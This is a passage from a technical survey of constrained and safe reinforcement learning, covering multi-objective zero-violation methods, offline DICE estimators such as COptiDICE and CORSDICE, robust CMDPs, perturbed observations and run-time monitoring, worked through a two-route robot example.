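Li and colleagues extend zero violation to tasks with several rewards, such as fast delivery and low energy use. Their algorithm, CSTRL, takes the owner's preference between the objectives and measures how far a policy falls short, on each objective, of the best value that any safe policy achieves. It weights these shortfalls by the preference and minimises a smooth version of the largest one. Minimising this score can produce any efficient compromise between the objectives, not just a corner of the set of achievable values, as with a weighted sum of rewards.

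CSTRL also combines overstated rewards with overstated costs, and needs a strictly safe policy with a known cost. With high probability, every policy it uses is safe, whether the limits apply to a whole run or to single steps. After K runs, its final policy is within order 1/√K of the best score, so reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many runs. CSTRL gets this policy by averaging occupancy measures, so it can deploy one safe policy instead of a random draw from many.

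If the owner hasn't settled on a preference, a second algorithm, PF-CSTRL, explores safely first, then computes a policy for any preference without further interaction. Its error is of order 1/√K + 1/√M, where M is the number of planning iterations.

Li and colleagues also analyze learners with less prior knowledge. If the learner knows a strictly safe policy but not its cost, it can estimate the cost cautiously and keep violation at zero. If it knows neither, it violates the constraints early on, while searching for a safe policy, but the total violation stays below a constant however long learning continues.

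### Learning from a simulator

With a simulator that can start from any state and action, exploration causes no harm, and the main question is how many samples are needed to learn a good policy. This number usually grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted loss of reward.

In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reach this rate with a final policy that violates no constraints. They tighten the constraints slightly during training, so estimation errors use up the spare room instead of violating the original constraints. Their bound on the number of samples grows as 1/φ², where φ is a margin by which some policy can satisfy every constraint, so halving φ quadruples the bound. A known lower bound for zero violation has the same dependence on φ. They also tested the algorithm on a queueing problem.

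Jiang and Ye obtain a rate of about 1/(Δε) instead, where Δ is the gap between the best corner of the feasible polytope and the next best. This gap is positive because a polytope has finitely many corners, even though policies can be arbitrarily close to optimal. Their algorithm first identifies an optimal corner from the samples. It then repeatedly solves the linear equations for that corner, adjusting the limits to make up for earlier errors, and averages the solutions.

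The new rate is an improvement only at extreme accuracy. For problems without safety limits, Jiang and Ye's bound is n⁴m log²(1/ε)/((1−γ)⁴Δε), compared with nm/((1−γ)³ε²) for the best worst-case methods. With 100 states, γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, their bound is smaller only when ε is below about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. With three states, the threshold is about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

Their guarantee also allows the final policy to exceed each limit by ε. A designer who cannot accept that could lower every limit by ε before training, provided that some policy still satisfies the lowered limits. Δ would then have to be the value for the problem with the lowered limits.

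## How is the method applied to logged data and large state spaces?

A robot that steers by camera cannot store its occupancy measure as a table, because an 84 × 84 pixel greyscale image with 256 shades has about 10^17,000 possible values. The robot will also hardly ever see the same image twice. With continuous readings such as speed, x(s,a) becomes a probability density, and there are infinitely many flow equations.

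Offline reinforcement learning uses a log of past behaviour. Averages over the logged steps replace sums over all states, and the ratio of the new policy's visit frequencies to the logged ones replaces the occupancy measure x. Neural networks estimate this ratio, including for states that aren't in the log. Because the robot doesn't explore, it avoids causing harm during learning, but its evidence is limited to what the log contains.

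### Rewriting the program as averages

Suppose each logged step records a state s, an action a, the reward, the cost and the next state s′. Let D(s,a) be the distribution that these steps come from. The density ratio is

w(s,a) = x(s,a)/D(s,a).

A ratio of 2 means that the new policy would visit the pair twice as often as the log does. Substituting x = wD into the average cost gives

Σ x(s,a)c(s,a) = Σ D(s,a)w(s,a)c(s,a),

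which is the average of w × c over the log. The average reward takes the same form.

As in the dual program, each flow equation is multiplied by a number V(s). Adding them up gives

(1−γ) Σ_s μ0(s)V(s) + Σ_{s,a} x(s,a)[γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a)V(s′) − V(s)] = 0.

If this holds for every V, every flow equation holds, because V can be 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. With x = wD, the second term is the average of w(s,a)[γV(s′) − V(s)] over the log. This average does not include the transition probabilities, because the logged next states are already samples from them. Estimating the first term requires only a sample of starting states.

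Suppose the two-route robot's log comes from a policy with p = 0.5, and each run has a one-in-ten chance of stopping after every step. The best policy under the limit b = 0.1 has p = 0.211.

| State and action | Share of the log | Occupancy of the best safe policy | Ratio w |
|---|---|---|---|
| J, short | 0.263 | 0.111 | 0.422 |
| J, long | 0.263 | 0.415 | 1.578 |
| H, return | 0.237 | 0.100 | 0.422 |
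| L, return | 0.237 | 0.374 | 1.578 |

The weighted average cost is 0.237 × 0.422 = 0.100, and the weighted average reward is 0.574. The log is enough to evaluate a safe policy that nobody has run, even though the logged robot's cost was more than twice the limit.

### The saddle point

Putting the ratio into the Lagrangian of the occupancy program gives

L = (1−γ) × (average of V over starting states) + λb + (average over the log of w(s,a)[r − λc + γV(s′) − V(s)]).

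The solution maximises L over w ≥ 0 and minimises it over V and λ ≥ 0. If w violates the flow equation for a state, changing V in that state can lower L without bound, and if w exceeds the cost limit, raising λ does the same. The best w therefore satisfies every constraint. This solution is a saddle point, where no change in w alone raises L and no change in V or λ alone lowers it.

A stochastic primal-dual method searches for this point by drawing a few samples at a time and making small changes to x and the multipliers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework Under a Linear Programming Formulation*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, applies such a method to the occupancy program. According to its abstract, the method achieves near-optimal returns within the safety constraints and is less sensitive to its settings than standard baselines, but the abstract gives no figures. The method still adjusts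 multipliers, so any gain in stability would have to come from optimizing over x, in which the problem is convex, rather than over the policy.

### COptiDICE

An early method for logged data, by Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, adds a penalty for straying from the log. It subtracts α times the average of f(w), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. With f(w) = (w−1)²/2, the best ratio has a formula:

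w = max(0, 1 + e/α), where e is the expected value of r − λc + γV(s′) − V(s).

The quantity e measures how much better the action is than V(s) predicts. An action with e = α gets double weight, and one with e below −α gets zero weight. Because w has a formula, the only remaining problem is a convex minimisation over V and λ. With neural networks, the method estimates e from a single logged next state, which introduces a bias unless the transitions are deterministic.

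Lee and colleagues point out that errors in the cost estimate matter more than errors in the reward. A policy can improve as long as the rewards rank actions correctly, but the limit applies to the actual size of the cost. COptiDICE therefore compares the limit with a pessimistic cost estimate. It computes this estimate by reweighting the logged steps to make the cost as high as possible, while keeping the weights within a distance ε of the original ones and preserving the flow equations. The designer chooses ε, and a larger value gives a more cautious policy.

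COptiDICE was tested on 10,000 random CMDPs with a cost limit of 0.1 and logs of 10 to 2,000 runs. When the logging policy was safe, with a cost of 0.09, estimating the transition probabilities from a small log and solving the linear program led to severe violations of the limit. When the logging policy had a cost of 0.11, every method violated the limit severely except the version of COptiDICE with a pessimistic cost estimate. That version generally met the limit but gave up some reward when the log was small.

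### Why a faster method lost track of cost

Later methods trained V with a semi-gradient, which treats the next state's value as a fixed target. This improved rewards on large problems, but Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that it changes what w measures. With a semi-gradient, w compares only action probabilities, π(a|s)/π_D(a|s), where π_D is the logging policy, and no longer reflects how often the new policy reaches s.

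In the robot example, the only action in the corridor is to return, so its action ratio is always 1. The estimated cost therefore stays at the log's value of 0.237, even for a robot that never enters the corridor, and λ keeps rising. With a cautious log, where p = 0.1, the estimate stays at 0.047, which is below the limit. λ then falls to zero, and nothing discourages the robot from taking the corridor on every trip.

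CORSDICE, the method of Kim and colleagues, keeps the semi-gradient but then uses the action ratios to solve the flow equations for the state ratio x(s)/D(s), and multiplies the action and state ratios together. For the robot, the state ratio in the corridor is 0.422, and including it gives the correct cost of 0.100. On three simulated movement tasks, this correction cut the typical error in estimated returns from 91 to 21 (Hopper), from 88 to 26 (HalfCheetah) and from 112 to 9 (Walker2d).

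They then compared methods on 38 tasks from DSRL, a collection of logs for safe reinforcement learning. Costs are normalised so that 1 equals the limit, and each figure is an average over 20 runs for each of five training seeds.

| | Copying safe runs only | COptiDICE | CORSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, 21 tasks: reward / cost | 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.48 / 1.78 | 0.40 / 0.71 |
| Bullet Safety Gym, 8 tasks: reward / cost | 0.49 / 0.84 | 0.59 / 1.47 | 0.54 / 0.77 |
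| MetaDrive driving, 9 tasks: reward / cost | 0.45 / 0.18 | 0.73 / 1.58 | 0.62 / 0.85 |
| Tasks with average cost below the limit | 30 of 38 | 12 of 38 | 38 of 38 |

COptiDICE's pessimistic estimate did not carry over well to these larger problems. Copying only the safe runs did surprisingly well on safety for such a simple method, and outside the driving tasks CORSDICE earned only 0.05 more reward than this method on average.

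One version of CORSDICE uses a diffusion model, a generative network that can represent complicated choices of action, and was tested on 26 tasks with a tighter limit. Only this version and FISOR, an earlier diffusion-based method, stayed within the limit on every task. This version earned more reward than FISOR on the Bullet tasks (0.47 against 0.39) and the driving tasks (0.43 against 0.36), and about the same on Safety-Gymnasium.

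### What the log has to cover

No method can learn about a route that is missing from the log. The usual measure of how well a log covers a policy is the concentrability coefficient C, the policy's largest density ratio, max x(s,a)/D(s,a). For the robot's best safe policy, C is 1.58 with the log above, 21 if the logging robot took the short route on 1% of trips, and infinite if it never took it.

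A large C makes estimates noisy. If each log has 10,000 independent steps and we know the ratios exactly, the standard error of the estimated cost is about 0.002 with the first log and 0.015 with the second, which has only about 47 steps in the corridor.

Full coverage requires a bounded ratio for every policy, including dangerous ones, so a driving log would have to include every kind of crash a bad driver could cause. Partial coverage requires this only for the best safe policy. The log must then include the roads a good driver would use, but it can omit driving off a bridge.

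Zhang, Peng and colleagues, in *Safe and Efficient* (2024), proved that partial coverage is enough even for convex objectives and limits. Their algorithm, POCC, uses the logged frequencies in place of D and loosens the constraints slightly to allow for sampling error. With n logged steps and enough iterations, both the loss of performance and the constraint violation are at most of order

C/((1−γ)√n),

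if the assumed bound on the ratios is close to C. Earlier bounds had (1−γ)² in the denominator, so the improvement is a factor of 10 at γ = 0.9. The theorem also assumes that the family of functions used for w contains the right answer, and that a second family can detect any violation of the flow equations.

The constants are large. For the robot with C = 1.58, suppose the two families together allow a million combinations. Guaranteeing a violation of at most 0.01 with 92% confidence would then take about 3.4 billion logged steps, even before accounting for optimisation error.

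POCC needed far less data in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested it on FrozenLake, an 8 × 8 grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes, using logs of 200 runs. POCC found a safe, optimal path even when the logged agent had moved completely at random. COptiDICE did well when 75% of the logged behaviour was optimal, but failed when most of it was random. Random movement covers a small grid thoroughly, including the holes, but it would be much harder to collect such complete data with a real car.

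Partial coverage is also difficult to verify, because the best safe policy is unknown until the problem is solved. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) handles this by capping the ratios at a chosen number. If the cap is at least C, and some covered policy satisfies the limits by some margin, the algorithm finds a near-optimal policy with zero violation, with high probability. If the cap is too low, the policy it finds is near-optimal only among policies that the log covers well, and it may violate the safety limits by as much as the reward lost because of the cap.

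Chen and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs a log of order

min(nm, n+k) × C/((1−γ)³ε²)

steps, where n, m and k are the numbers of states, actions and limits, and ε is the permitted loss of total discounted reward. The n + k comes from the corners of the linear program, which have at most n + k positive entries. With 100 states, four actions, one limit, γ = 0.9, C = 10 and ε = 1, the formula gives about a million steps, ignoring constants.

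### From ratios back to a policy

To choose an action, the robot needs π(a|s), which is proportional to w(s,a)D(s,a). In a small grid, we can estimate D by counting. Counting fails with camera images because the same image almost never appears twice, so COptiDICE trains a network to copy the logged actions, weighting each one by w.

*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) shows that this last step can fail when data is finite. In its example, which has only two states and two actions, weighted copying would find the best policy from unlimited data. From a finite log, it returns a worse policy with a probability that doesn't shrink as the log grows.

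Small logs also cause problems for the robot. Suppose a log has 100 decisions at the junction, each with a 1% chance of "short", and we know the exact ratios.

| Short trips in the log | Probability | Copied value of p | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 2 or more | 26% | 0.35 or more | 0.17 or more |

The copied policy breaks the limit of 0.1 in about a quarter of such logs, although every ratio is correct.

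Ko and colleagues avoid the copying step by making the policy one of the unknowns. They also found that when neural networks or other restricted families represent w and V, some saddle points can be wrong, even if the families contain the correct solution. Their method, PDOCRL, rules these out by requiring the family of value functions to include the values of every candidate policy. The number of samples it then needs to come within ε of the best reward and of each limit grows as 1/ε². It requires only partial coverage and no knowledge of D. They describe its results on the Bullet tasks as competitive with strong baselines, including COptiDICE.

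### Self-Alignment for Safety

Han, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, adjust an already trained agent when it is used, whereas the methods so far train a new policy. Their method, Self-Alignment for Safety (SAS), works with a decision transformer, a network that predicts the next action from a sequence of earlier states and actions. An added component predicts the next state, so the agent can simulate whole runs and estimate its occupancy measure from them.

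SAS then proceeds as follows:

1. Imagine five runs from the starting state and give each step an energy of −log x(s,a), which is high for rarely visited pairs.
2. Choose the run with the lowest peak in energy, and use the five steps leading up to the peak as a prompt.
3. Imagine five more runs with this prompt. Choose the run with the most steps on which a Lyapunov score, a measure of stability based on the energies, does not rise.
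4. Take a new five-step prompt from that run and let the agent act with it. The network's parameters stay the same.

Han and colleagues applied SAS to two kinds of transformer, one of which, CDT, was trained with cost information. Over 12 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, SAS lowered CDT's average normalised cost from 1.18 to 0.895, while its reward stayed at 0.39. The number of tasks within the cost limit rose from three to nine, though in PointGoal1 the cost rose from 1.12 to 1.27. Copying safe runs gave a lower average cost of 0.602, but a reward of only 0.151.

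SAS also reduced early failures, such as falls, in simulated walking. With the ordinary decision transformer, the share of runs that failed early dropped from 54% to 46% for Walker2d trained on medium-quality data, and from 20% to 10% for Humanoid trained on expert data.

CDT with SAS compares less favourably with FISOR. Averaged over the eight Bullet tasks, it has a reward of 0.35 and a cost of 0.51, while FISOR has a reward of 0.39 and a cost of 0.10. This contradicts the claim that SAS generally earns more reward, at least for these tasks. The rest of the comparison looks unreliable. FISOR's listed scores for both PointGoal tasks equal its average over nine other tasks in Kim and colleagues' results, and its listed scores for both PointButton tasks equal its CarButton2 score in the same results.

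### Does high density imply safety?

The theory behind SAS defines a region of state–action pairs that the agent visits often enough:

x(s,a) ≥ d/(C_max × C),

where x counts expected visits, d is the limit on total discounted cost, C_max is the largest possible cost of one step and C measures coverage. Han and colleagues call this a sufficient condition for meeting the cost limit, but it contains no term for the cost of the pair in question.

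For a counterexample, let d = 1 and C_max = 1 in the robot example, and suppose the logged robot took the short route on 90% of trips. The coverage coefficient of the best safe policy is then 0.789/0.1 = 7.9, and the threshold is 0.127 visits. A robot that repeats the logged behaviour is expected to visit the corridor 4.26 times and the safe road 0.47 times. Every pair it visits is inside the region, but its cost is more than four times the limit.

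A robot that takes the short route on 2% of trips visits the corridor 0.095 times on average. Its cost is far below the limit, yet the corridor now falls outside the region. The condition is therefore met at the hazard when the robot visits it often and fails when visits are rare, the reverse of what a safety constraint should do. The guarantee for SAS doesn't help because it bounds the probability of leaving a density-based region, not the probability of exceeding the cost limit.

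Limiting the ratio would work if the logged data were also safe. If the new policy visits no pair more than R times as often as the log does, its cost is at most R times the log's cost. A log with p = 0.02 has a total cost of 0.095, so any policy with R up to about 10 meets the limit of 1. The log with p = 0.9 has a cost of 4.26, so staying close to it does not guarantee that a policy meets the limit.

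Han and colleagues attribute their results to expert demonstrations that mostly stay in safe areas, and they list the reliance on density instead of explicit costs as a limitation. The logs contain some unsafe runs, with total costs of up to 100 in PointGoal1 and 400 in CarPush2, compared with limits of 20 to 80. An informative test would use logs in which most runs are unsafe, as Lee and colleagues did for COptiDICE.

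### Collecting taxes in New York

*Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2011) describes a tax collection system that IBM and New York State's tax department built using logged records of what staff did in each case and how much the debtor then paid. The system modeled collection as a constrained MDP and began operating in December 2009.

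The law requires a warrant before the department can levy a debtor's money or seize property. The system keeps separate states for cases with and without a warrant, so it can apply this rule by banning both actions in cases without one. A further constraint keeps the staff time used within the hours available.

The staffing limit also affects earlier decisions, because a warrant brings in more money if someone will have time to follow it with a levy.

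Collections rose by $83 million, or 8%, from 2009 to 2010, with the same resources. The usual yearly increase of 2–4% would have been about $21 million to $42 million, so collections rose by $41 million to $62 million more than usual. The department issued 9% fewer warrants and collected 22% more per warrant. It served 3% fewer levies and collected 11% more per levy. In all, 35,000 fewer taxpayers faced warrants or levies.

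Taft (2011) reported in *IBM Analytics Helps New York State Recover $83 Million in Taxes* that IBM and the state credited the software with the gain in their announcement. But a before-and-after comparison shows only that collections rose when the system was in use. A recovering economy, a change in tax law or an unusually poor 2009 could also explain the rise, and one earlier trend figure is not enough to separate these causes. Neither account mentions a control group, and both rely on figures from the organisations that built or used the system.

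The 22% rise in average revenue per warrant could come partly from dropping warrants that brought in nothing. If all of the 9% of warrants the department cut were of this kind, the average would have risen by 10% without any extra revenue. But total warrant revenue also rose by about 11%, since there were 9% fewer warrants and each brought in 22% more on average. To measure the system's own contribution, the department could have randomly assigned similar cases to the old rules or the new system during the same months.

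## What happens when the model, the starting state or the observations are wrong?

The robot's policy with p = 0.211 has an average cost of 0.100, which is the limit, so any error that raises the cost breaks the limit. Suppose the junction is slippery and "long" leads into the corridor 5% of the time. The robot then enters the corridor on 0.211 + 0.05 × 0.789 = 25% of trips instead of 21%, and its average cost rises to 0.119. Because a step in the corridor earns more than one on the safe road, its average reward also rises, from 0.574 to 0.592, so an owner who watches only the reward would think the robot had improved.

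A wrong starting state does more damage. If the robot starts in the corridor, its average cost is

0.1 + 0.426p = 0.190.

The first step alone reaches the limit of 0.1, so only "always long" meets it. With both errors, even "always long" reaches 0.121, and no policy meets the limit.

### Why the best policy depends on the start

An ordinary MDP has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, because the best action in a state depends only on the rewards that can follow. A safety limit, however, applies to the whole run, so the risk that the robot may take at the junction depends on how much of the allowance it has already used on the way from its starting state.

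| Starting state | Average cost | Highest p within b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | 0.474p | 0.211 |
| Safe road | 0.426p | 0.235 |
| Corridor | 0.1 + 0.426p | 0 |
| Junction or corridor, equally likely | 0.05 + 0.450p | 0.111 |

In the last row, the limit holds only on average over the starting states. Runs have an expected cost of 0.053 when they start at the junction and 0.147 when they start in the corridor. If the limit should hold from each start separately, the robot can remember where it started and use the matching p. The designer then has to solve one program per starting state.

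Tercan and Ozay, in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use the dual program to avoid solving the problem again for every start. The starting distribution appears in the dual's objective but not in its constraints. The values V and multipliers λ found for one starting distribution therefore satisfy the constraints for any other distribution μ1, and they give an upper bound:

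best safe reward from μ1 ≤ (1−γ) Σ_s μ1(s)V(s) + Σ_i λ_i b_i.

The robot's solution for the junction has V(H) = 5.263 and λ = 1. For a start in the corridor, the bound is 0.1 × 5.263 + 0.1 = 0.626, which is what "always long" earns from there. The bound limits how much reward a better-suited policy could add. To check whether the old policy is still safe, the designer has to calculate its cost from the new start, which is just a weighted average of its costs from the individual states.

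Tercan and Ozay tested the bound on 100 random CMDPs, each with 100 states, three actions and two limits. They solved each one for a uniform starting distribution, then applied the bound to 150 other starting distributions. The median gap between the bound and the true best reward was 0.014% for the distributions closest to uniform and 0.297% for the farthest. A bound based on how far the program's solution can change had median gaps of 2% to 9%, and one based on concavity had gaps of 9% to 61%.

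They also simulated a pendulum standing at the surface of a body of water, with limits on time under water and on energy. They computed the best policy for a start near upright, a start hanging down and a uniform start, then tested each policy on 100 random starting distributions. A policy passed if it met both limits and lost at most 0.01 of reward. The policy computed for the upright start passed on 33 distributions, the one for the hanging start on one, and the one for the uniform start on 51.

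The upright policy usually failed by using too much energy. A pendulum that starts upright rarely reaches other positions, so energy wasted in those positions hardly counted towards the policy's limit. The hanging-down policy met the limits in more cases but was often too cautious to keep its reward loss below 0.01. Tercan and Ozay used the dual bound to confirm 26, 1 and 51 of the passes in 0.03 seconds, whereas solving every case again took about 16 minutes.

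### How far an error in the model can spread

Suppose that, for every state and action, the model misplaces at most a fraction δ of the next-state probability. For the slippery junction, δ = 0.05. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) tracks how much the predicted and true state distributions overlap. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1−δ of the previous overlap, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1−δ)^t.

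The occupancy measure weights step t by (1−γ)γ^t. Adding up the missing overlap with these weights gives, for a fixed policy and a cost between 0 and 1,

change in average cost ≤ γδ/(1−γ+γδ) ≤ γδ/(1−γ).

The sum of the absolute changes in x is at most twice as large. The simpler bound on the right grows in proportion to the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). It corresponds to the original "simulation lemma", which has (1−γ)² in the denominator because it bounds total discounted reward.

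| γ | Simple bound | Tight bound | Actual change for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.019 |
| 0.99 | 4.95 | 0.83 | 0.020 |
| 0.999 | 49.95 | 0.98 | 0.020 |

An average cost between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1, so the simple bound is uninformative in the last two rows. The actual change in the robot's average cost barely grows because the robot returns to the junction after every trip, and a slip on one trip does not affect the next.

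A different kind of system reaches the tight bound. For example, a robot should stay in a safe room forever but has a 5% chance at each step of falling down a shaft it cannot leave. At γ = 0.99, it spends 83% of its discounted time in the shaft, which exactly equals the tight bound. Small errors are therefore most dangerous where the system cannot recover. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that, because the dependence on the horizon is unavoidable, improvements have to come from how the model is trained.

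An error also matters only at the state–action pairs the policy visits. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) uses the average model error, weighted by real visit frequencies. If a new starting distribution makes no state–action pair more than κ times as frequent as before, the average error grows by at most a factor of κ. If the policy now visits pairs it never visited before, no such κ exists.

### Planning for the worst model

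A robust CMDP replaces the single transition model P with a set of possible models. The solution is a policy with the highest worst-case reward among those that meet every limit under every model in the set. If the true P lies outside the set, the policy is not guaranteed to meet the limits.

Suppose "long" may lead into the corridor up to 5% of the time, and "short" may lead to the safe road up to 5% of the time. The worst-case cost is 0.474(0.05 + 0.95p), which occurs when only "long" slips. The worst-case reward is 0.474(1 + 0.95p), which occurs when only "short" slips, because the safe road gives less reward. The best robust policy has p = 0.170 and a guaranteed reward of 0.550.

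The robot has only one number to choose, but larger problems can no longer be written as a linear program. Each P has its own flow equations and therefore its own occupancy polytope. A program could use a separate table for each model, but all the tables would have to come from the same policy, and that requirement is not linear, as with two discount factors.

Lagrange multipliers don't remove the difficulty when reward and cost have different worst-case models. Under a single model, reward minus λ times cost is a weighted sum over one occupancy measure, but here reward and cost are summed over different measures. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) shows that the gradients of the objective and the constraint can then cancel, which traps a policy-gradient method at a poor policy.

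The remedy, EpiRC-PGS, starts with a guess y for the lowest achievable worst-case objective (here a cost to minimise, not a reward to maximise). It then minimises the larger of two quantities: the amount by which the worst-case objective exceeds y, and the worst constraint violation. If both can be brought to zero or below, y is achievable and the method tries a lower guess; otherwise, it tries a higher one. Each update follows the gradient of only the larger quantity, so the two gradients are never added and cannot cancel.

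An erratum has withdrawn the 2024 paper's claim that this method finds a policy within ε of optimal after about 1/ε⁴ worst-case evaluations. The proof assumed that letting a player also choose averages of the allowed points would not change the value of a minimax problem, but it can. For example, suppose one player picks −1 or 1, and an opponent then picks a number between −1 and 1 to maximize the product. The opponent can always get 1. If the first player may also pick 0, the average of −1 and 1, doing so limits the opponent to 0.

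*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with three states, two actions and two possible models. The worst-case total cost is 0.505 for always taking one action and 0.1 for always taking the other. But any small change to the worse policy raises its worst-case cost, so a method that makes small improvements gets stuck at that policy.

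Finding a nearly optimal policy for a robust CMDP is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether any policy meets the limits. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case of either problem in polynomial time. This holds even if the errors in different state–action pairs are independent, a property called rectangularity. With rectangular errors, however, dynamic programming can efficiently compute a given policy's worst-case cost, so a designer can search for a policy by any method and then check the result.

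Rectangularity can make the set of possible models too large. If the same floor polish makes ten junctions slippery, their slip rates rise and fall together, but a rectangular set also includes combinations in which each junction has its own worst rate. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) criticises worst-case planning as overly pessimistic and points to methods that average over a chosen quantile of the possible models.

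### A faster method and its assumptions

*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) removes the search over y. Its method, RNPG, minimises the larger of J₀/w and the greatest value of J_i − B_i + ξ over all constraints. Here J₀ is the worst-case objective cost, w is a large fixed number, J_i is the worst-case total of cost i, B_i is the limit on that total, and ξ is a safety margin. When a serious violation makes the second quantity larger than the first, RNPG reduces the cost responsible for it. Otherwise it reduces the objective cost.

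They prove that RNPG returns a policy that violates no limit and is within ε of the best, after a number of updates of order 1/(ξ²ε²). If ξ is unknown, the number is of order 1/ε⁴ and the policy may exceed each limit by ε. The first guarantee rests on three assumptions, and the robot satisfies none of them:

- The best policy must meet every limit with at least ξ to spare. The robot's best robust policy uses the whole limit in the worst case. (A designer can lower the limits by ξ first, and the guarantee then compares RNPG with the best policy under the lower limits.)
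- No transition may be more than β/γ times as likely as in the nominal model, for some β below 1. At γ = 0.9, this allows increases of less than 11%, and at γ = 0.99 about 1%. A slip that the nominal model considers impossible is not allowed at all.
- One policy must minimise the combined score from every starting state. The robot needs a different p for each start.

Ganguly and colleagues say the second assumption requires the nominal model to allow every transition that could occur, but the inequality is a much stronger condition. The guarantee for unknown ξ drops only the first assumption. Because of these restrictions, such a guarantee can be consistent with the 2026 hardness result.

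The experiments did not use a known ξ. RNPG ran about two to four times as fast as EpiRC-PGS at γ = 0.9 and three to six times as fast at γ = 0.995. In one test, set on a river with six islands where the danger increased downstream, RNPG was the only method compared that found a policy within the limit.

### Disturbed observations

Sensor faults and deliberate tampering change what the agent observes but not how the world responds to its actions, so the occupancy polytope stays the same. An agent that reacts to false readings in effect follows a different policy, which corresponds to a different point in the polytope. If that policy earns more reward than the best safe policy, it must exceed the safety limit, because no policy within the limit can earn more than the best safe one.

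Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) showed this in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, using simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots. In the Run tasks, the agents had to go fast without breaking a speed limit or crossing a boundary. In the Circle tasks, they earned reward for circling but had to stay inside a smaller region. The agents had learned with a primal-dual method and had almost no violations when their observations were correct.

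Random errors were often fairly harmless, as were errors chosen to change the agent's actions as much as possible. Errors chosen this way tended to reduce reward, which could keep the agent away from danger altogether. Small errors that steered the agent towards higher cost or higher reward were much worse. The table gives average reward and cost per episode, with and without errors that steer the agent towards higher reward. The robust agents had trained with errors of this kind.

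| Task | Ordinary agent, correct readings | Ordinary agent, disturbed | Robust agent, correct readings | Robust agent, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184 | 498 / 0 | 552 / 0.04 |
| Drone, Run | 346 / 0 | 359 / 79 | 226 / 0 | 242 / 6.6 |
| Ant, Run | 703 / 1.3 | 714 / 121 | 596 / 0 | 679 / 1.6 |
| Car, Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 296 / 89 | 275 / 0 | 281 / 1.7 |
| Drone, Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 122 / 20 | 358 / 0.5 | 364 / 2.4 |
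| Ant, Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 232 / 81 | 123 / 0.5 | 129 / 3.0 |

In four of the six tasks, the ordinary agent's reward rose while its cost increased sharply, so an alarm triggered by falling reward would not have gone off. In the other two, reward fell noticeably.

Training under harmful disturbances reduced the cost in every task, but it lowered reward under correct readings by 11% (Car, Run) to 49% (Drone, Circle). Training with random noise gave little protection in most tasks. A penalty that discouraged the agent from reacting strongly to small changes in its readings helped in Car, Run but failed in Ant, Run, where the cost under disturbance was still 123. The tests used disturbances of the same size as those in training, so they don't show how the robust agents would handle larger errors.

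Liu and colleagues also bound the extra cost using how quickly the policy's action probabilities change with the readings. If a disturbance can shift those probabilities by at most 0.01 in each state, the bound on the increase in the robot's total discounted cost is 2.7, almost three times the cost limit of 1. The actual increase from raising p by 0.01 is only 0.05.

### Tightened limits, robust training and monitoring

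The simplest defence is to plan with a lower cost limit, and the problem remains a linear program. If the robot's designer expects slips of up to 5%, planning with b = 0.080 gives p = 0.170 and keeps the true cost within the actual limit of 0.1. The planned reward falls from 0.574 to 0.554. The general bound is too loose to help choose this margin, because it allows the cost to rise by 0.31, more than three times the limit.

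| Average cost | p = 0.211 | p = 0.170 | Always long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model correct | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 5% slip | 0.119 | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| Start in the corridor | 0.190 | 0.172 | 0.100 |
| Both errors | 0.207 | 0.190 | 0.121 |

A margin protects only against the error for which the designer chose it. It can also reduce reward by more than the estimate from the multiplier. With the medium road available, lowering the limit from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces reward by 0.129, while the estimate from the multiplier at 0.2 is only 0.029.

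For this one kind of slip, robust planning also gives p = 0.170. Its advantage over a lower limit appears when errors affect some routes more than others. If a second safe road had a dry junction, a robust planner could send the robot that way, while a lower limit would treat both roads alike. But the designer has to specify the possible errors, and the hardness result rules out an efficient method that works for every problem.

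Monitoring does not require a list of possible errors in advance, but how quickly it detects an error depends on what it measures. A monitor that counts only passages through the corridor needs about 690 trips to distinguish a rate of 25% from the planned 21%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. The robot makes about 27 extra passages during those trips. A monitor that compares each transition with the model can raise the alarm at the first slip, after about 25 trips on average, because "long" never leads to the corridor in the model.

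Other run-time methods intervene before harm occurs. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* lists shields that enforce logical rules, filters that keep the system within a safe set of states, and layers that correct unsafe actions. These can stop the robot from choosing short, but not from slipping after it has chosen long. Tampered readings can also mislead a monitor that shares the agent's sensors, so such a monitor needs a separate sensor, such as a pressure mat at the corridor entrance.

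## Can limits on visit frequencies protect against a wrong reward or a missing cost?

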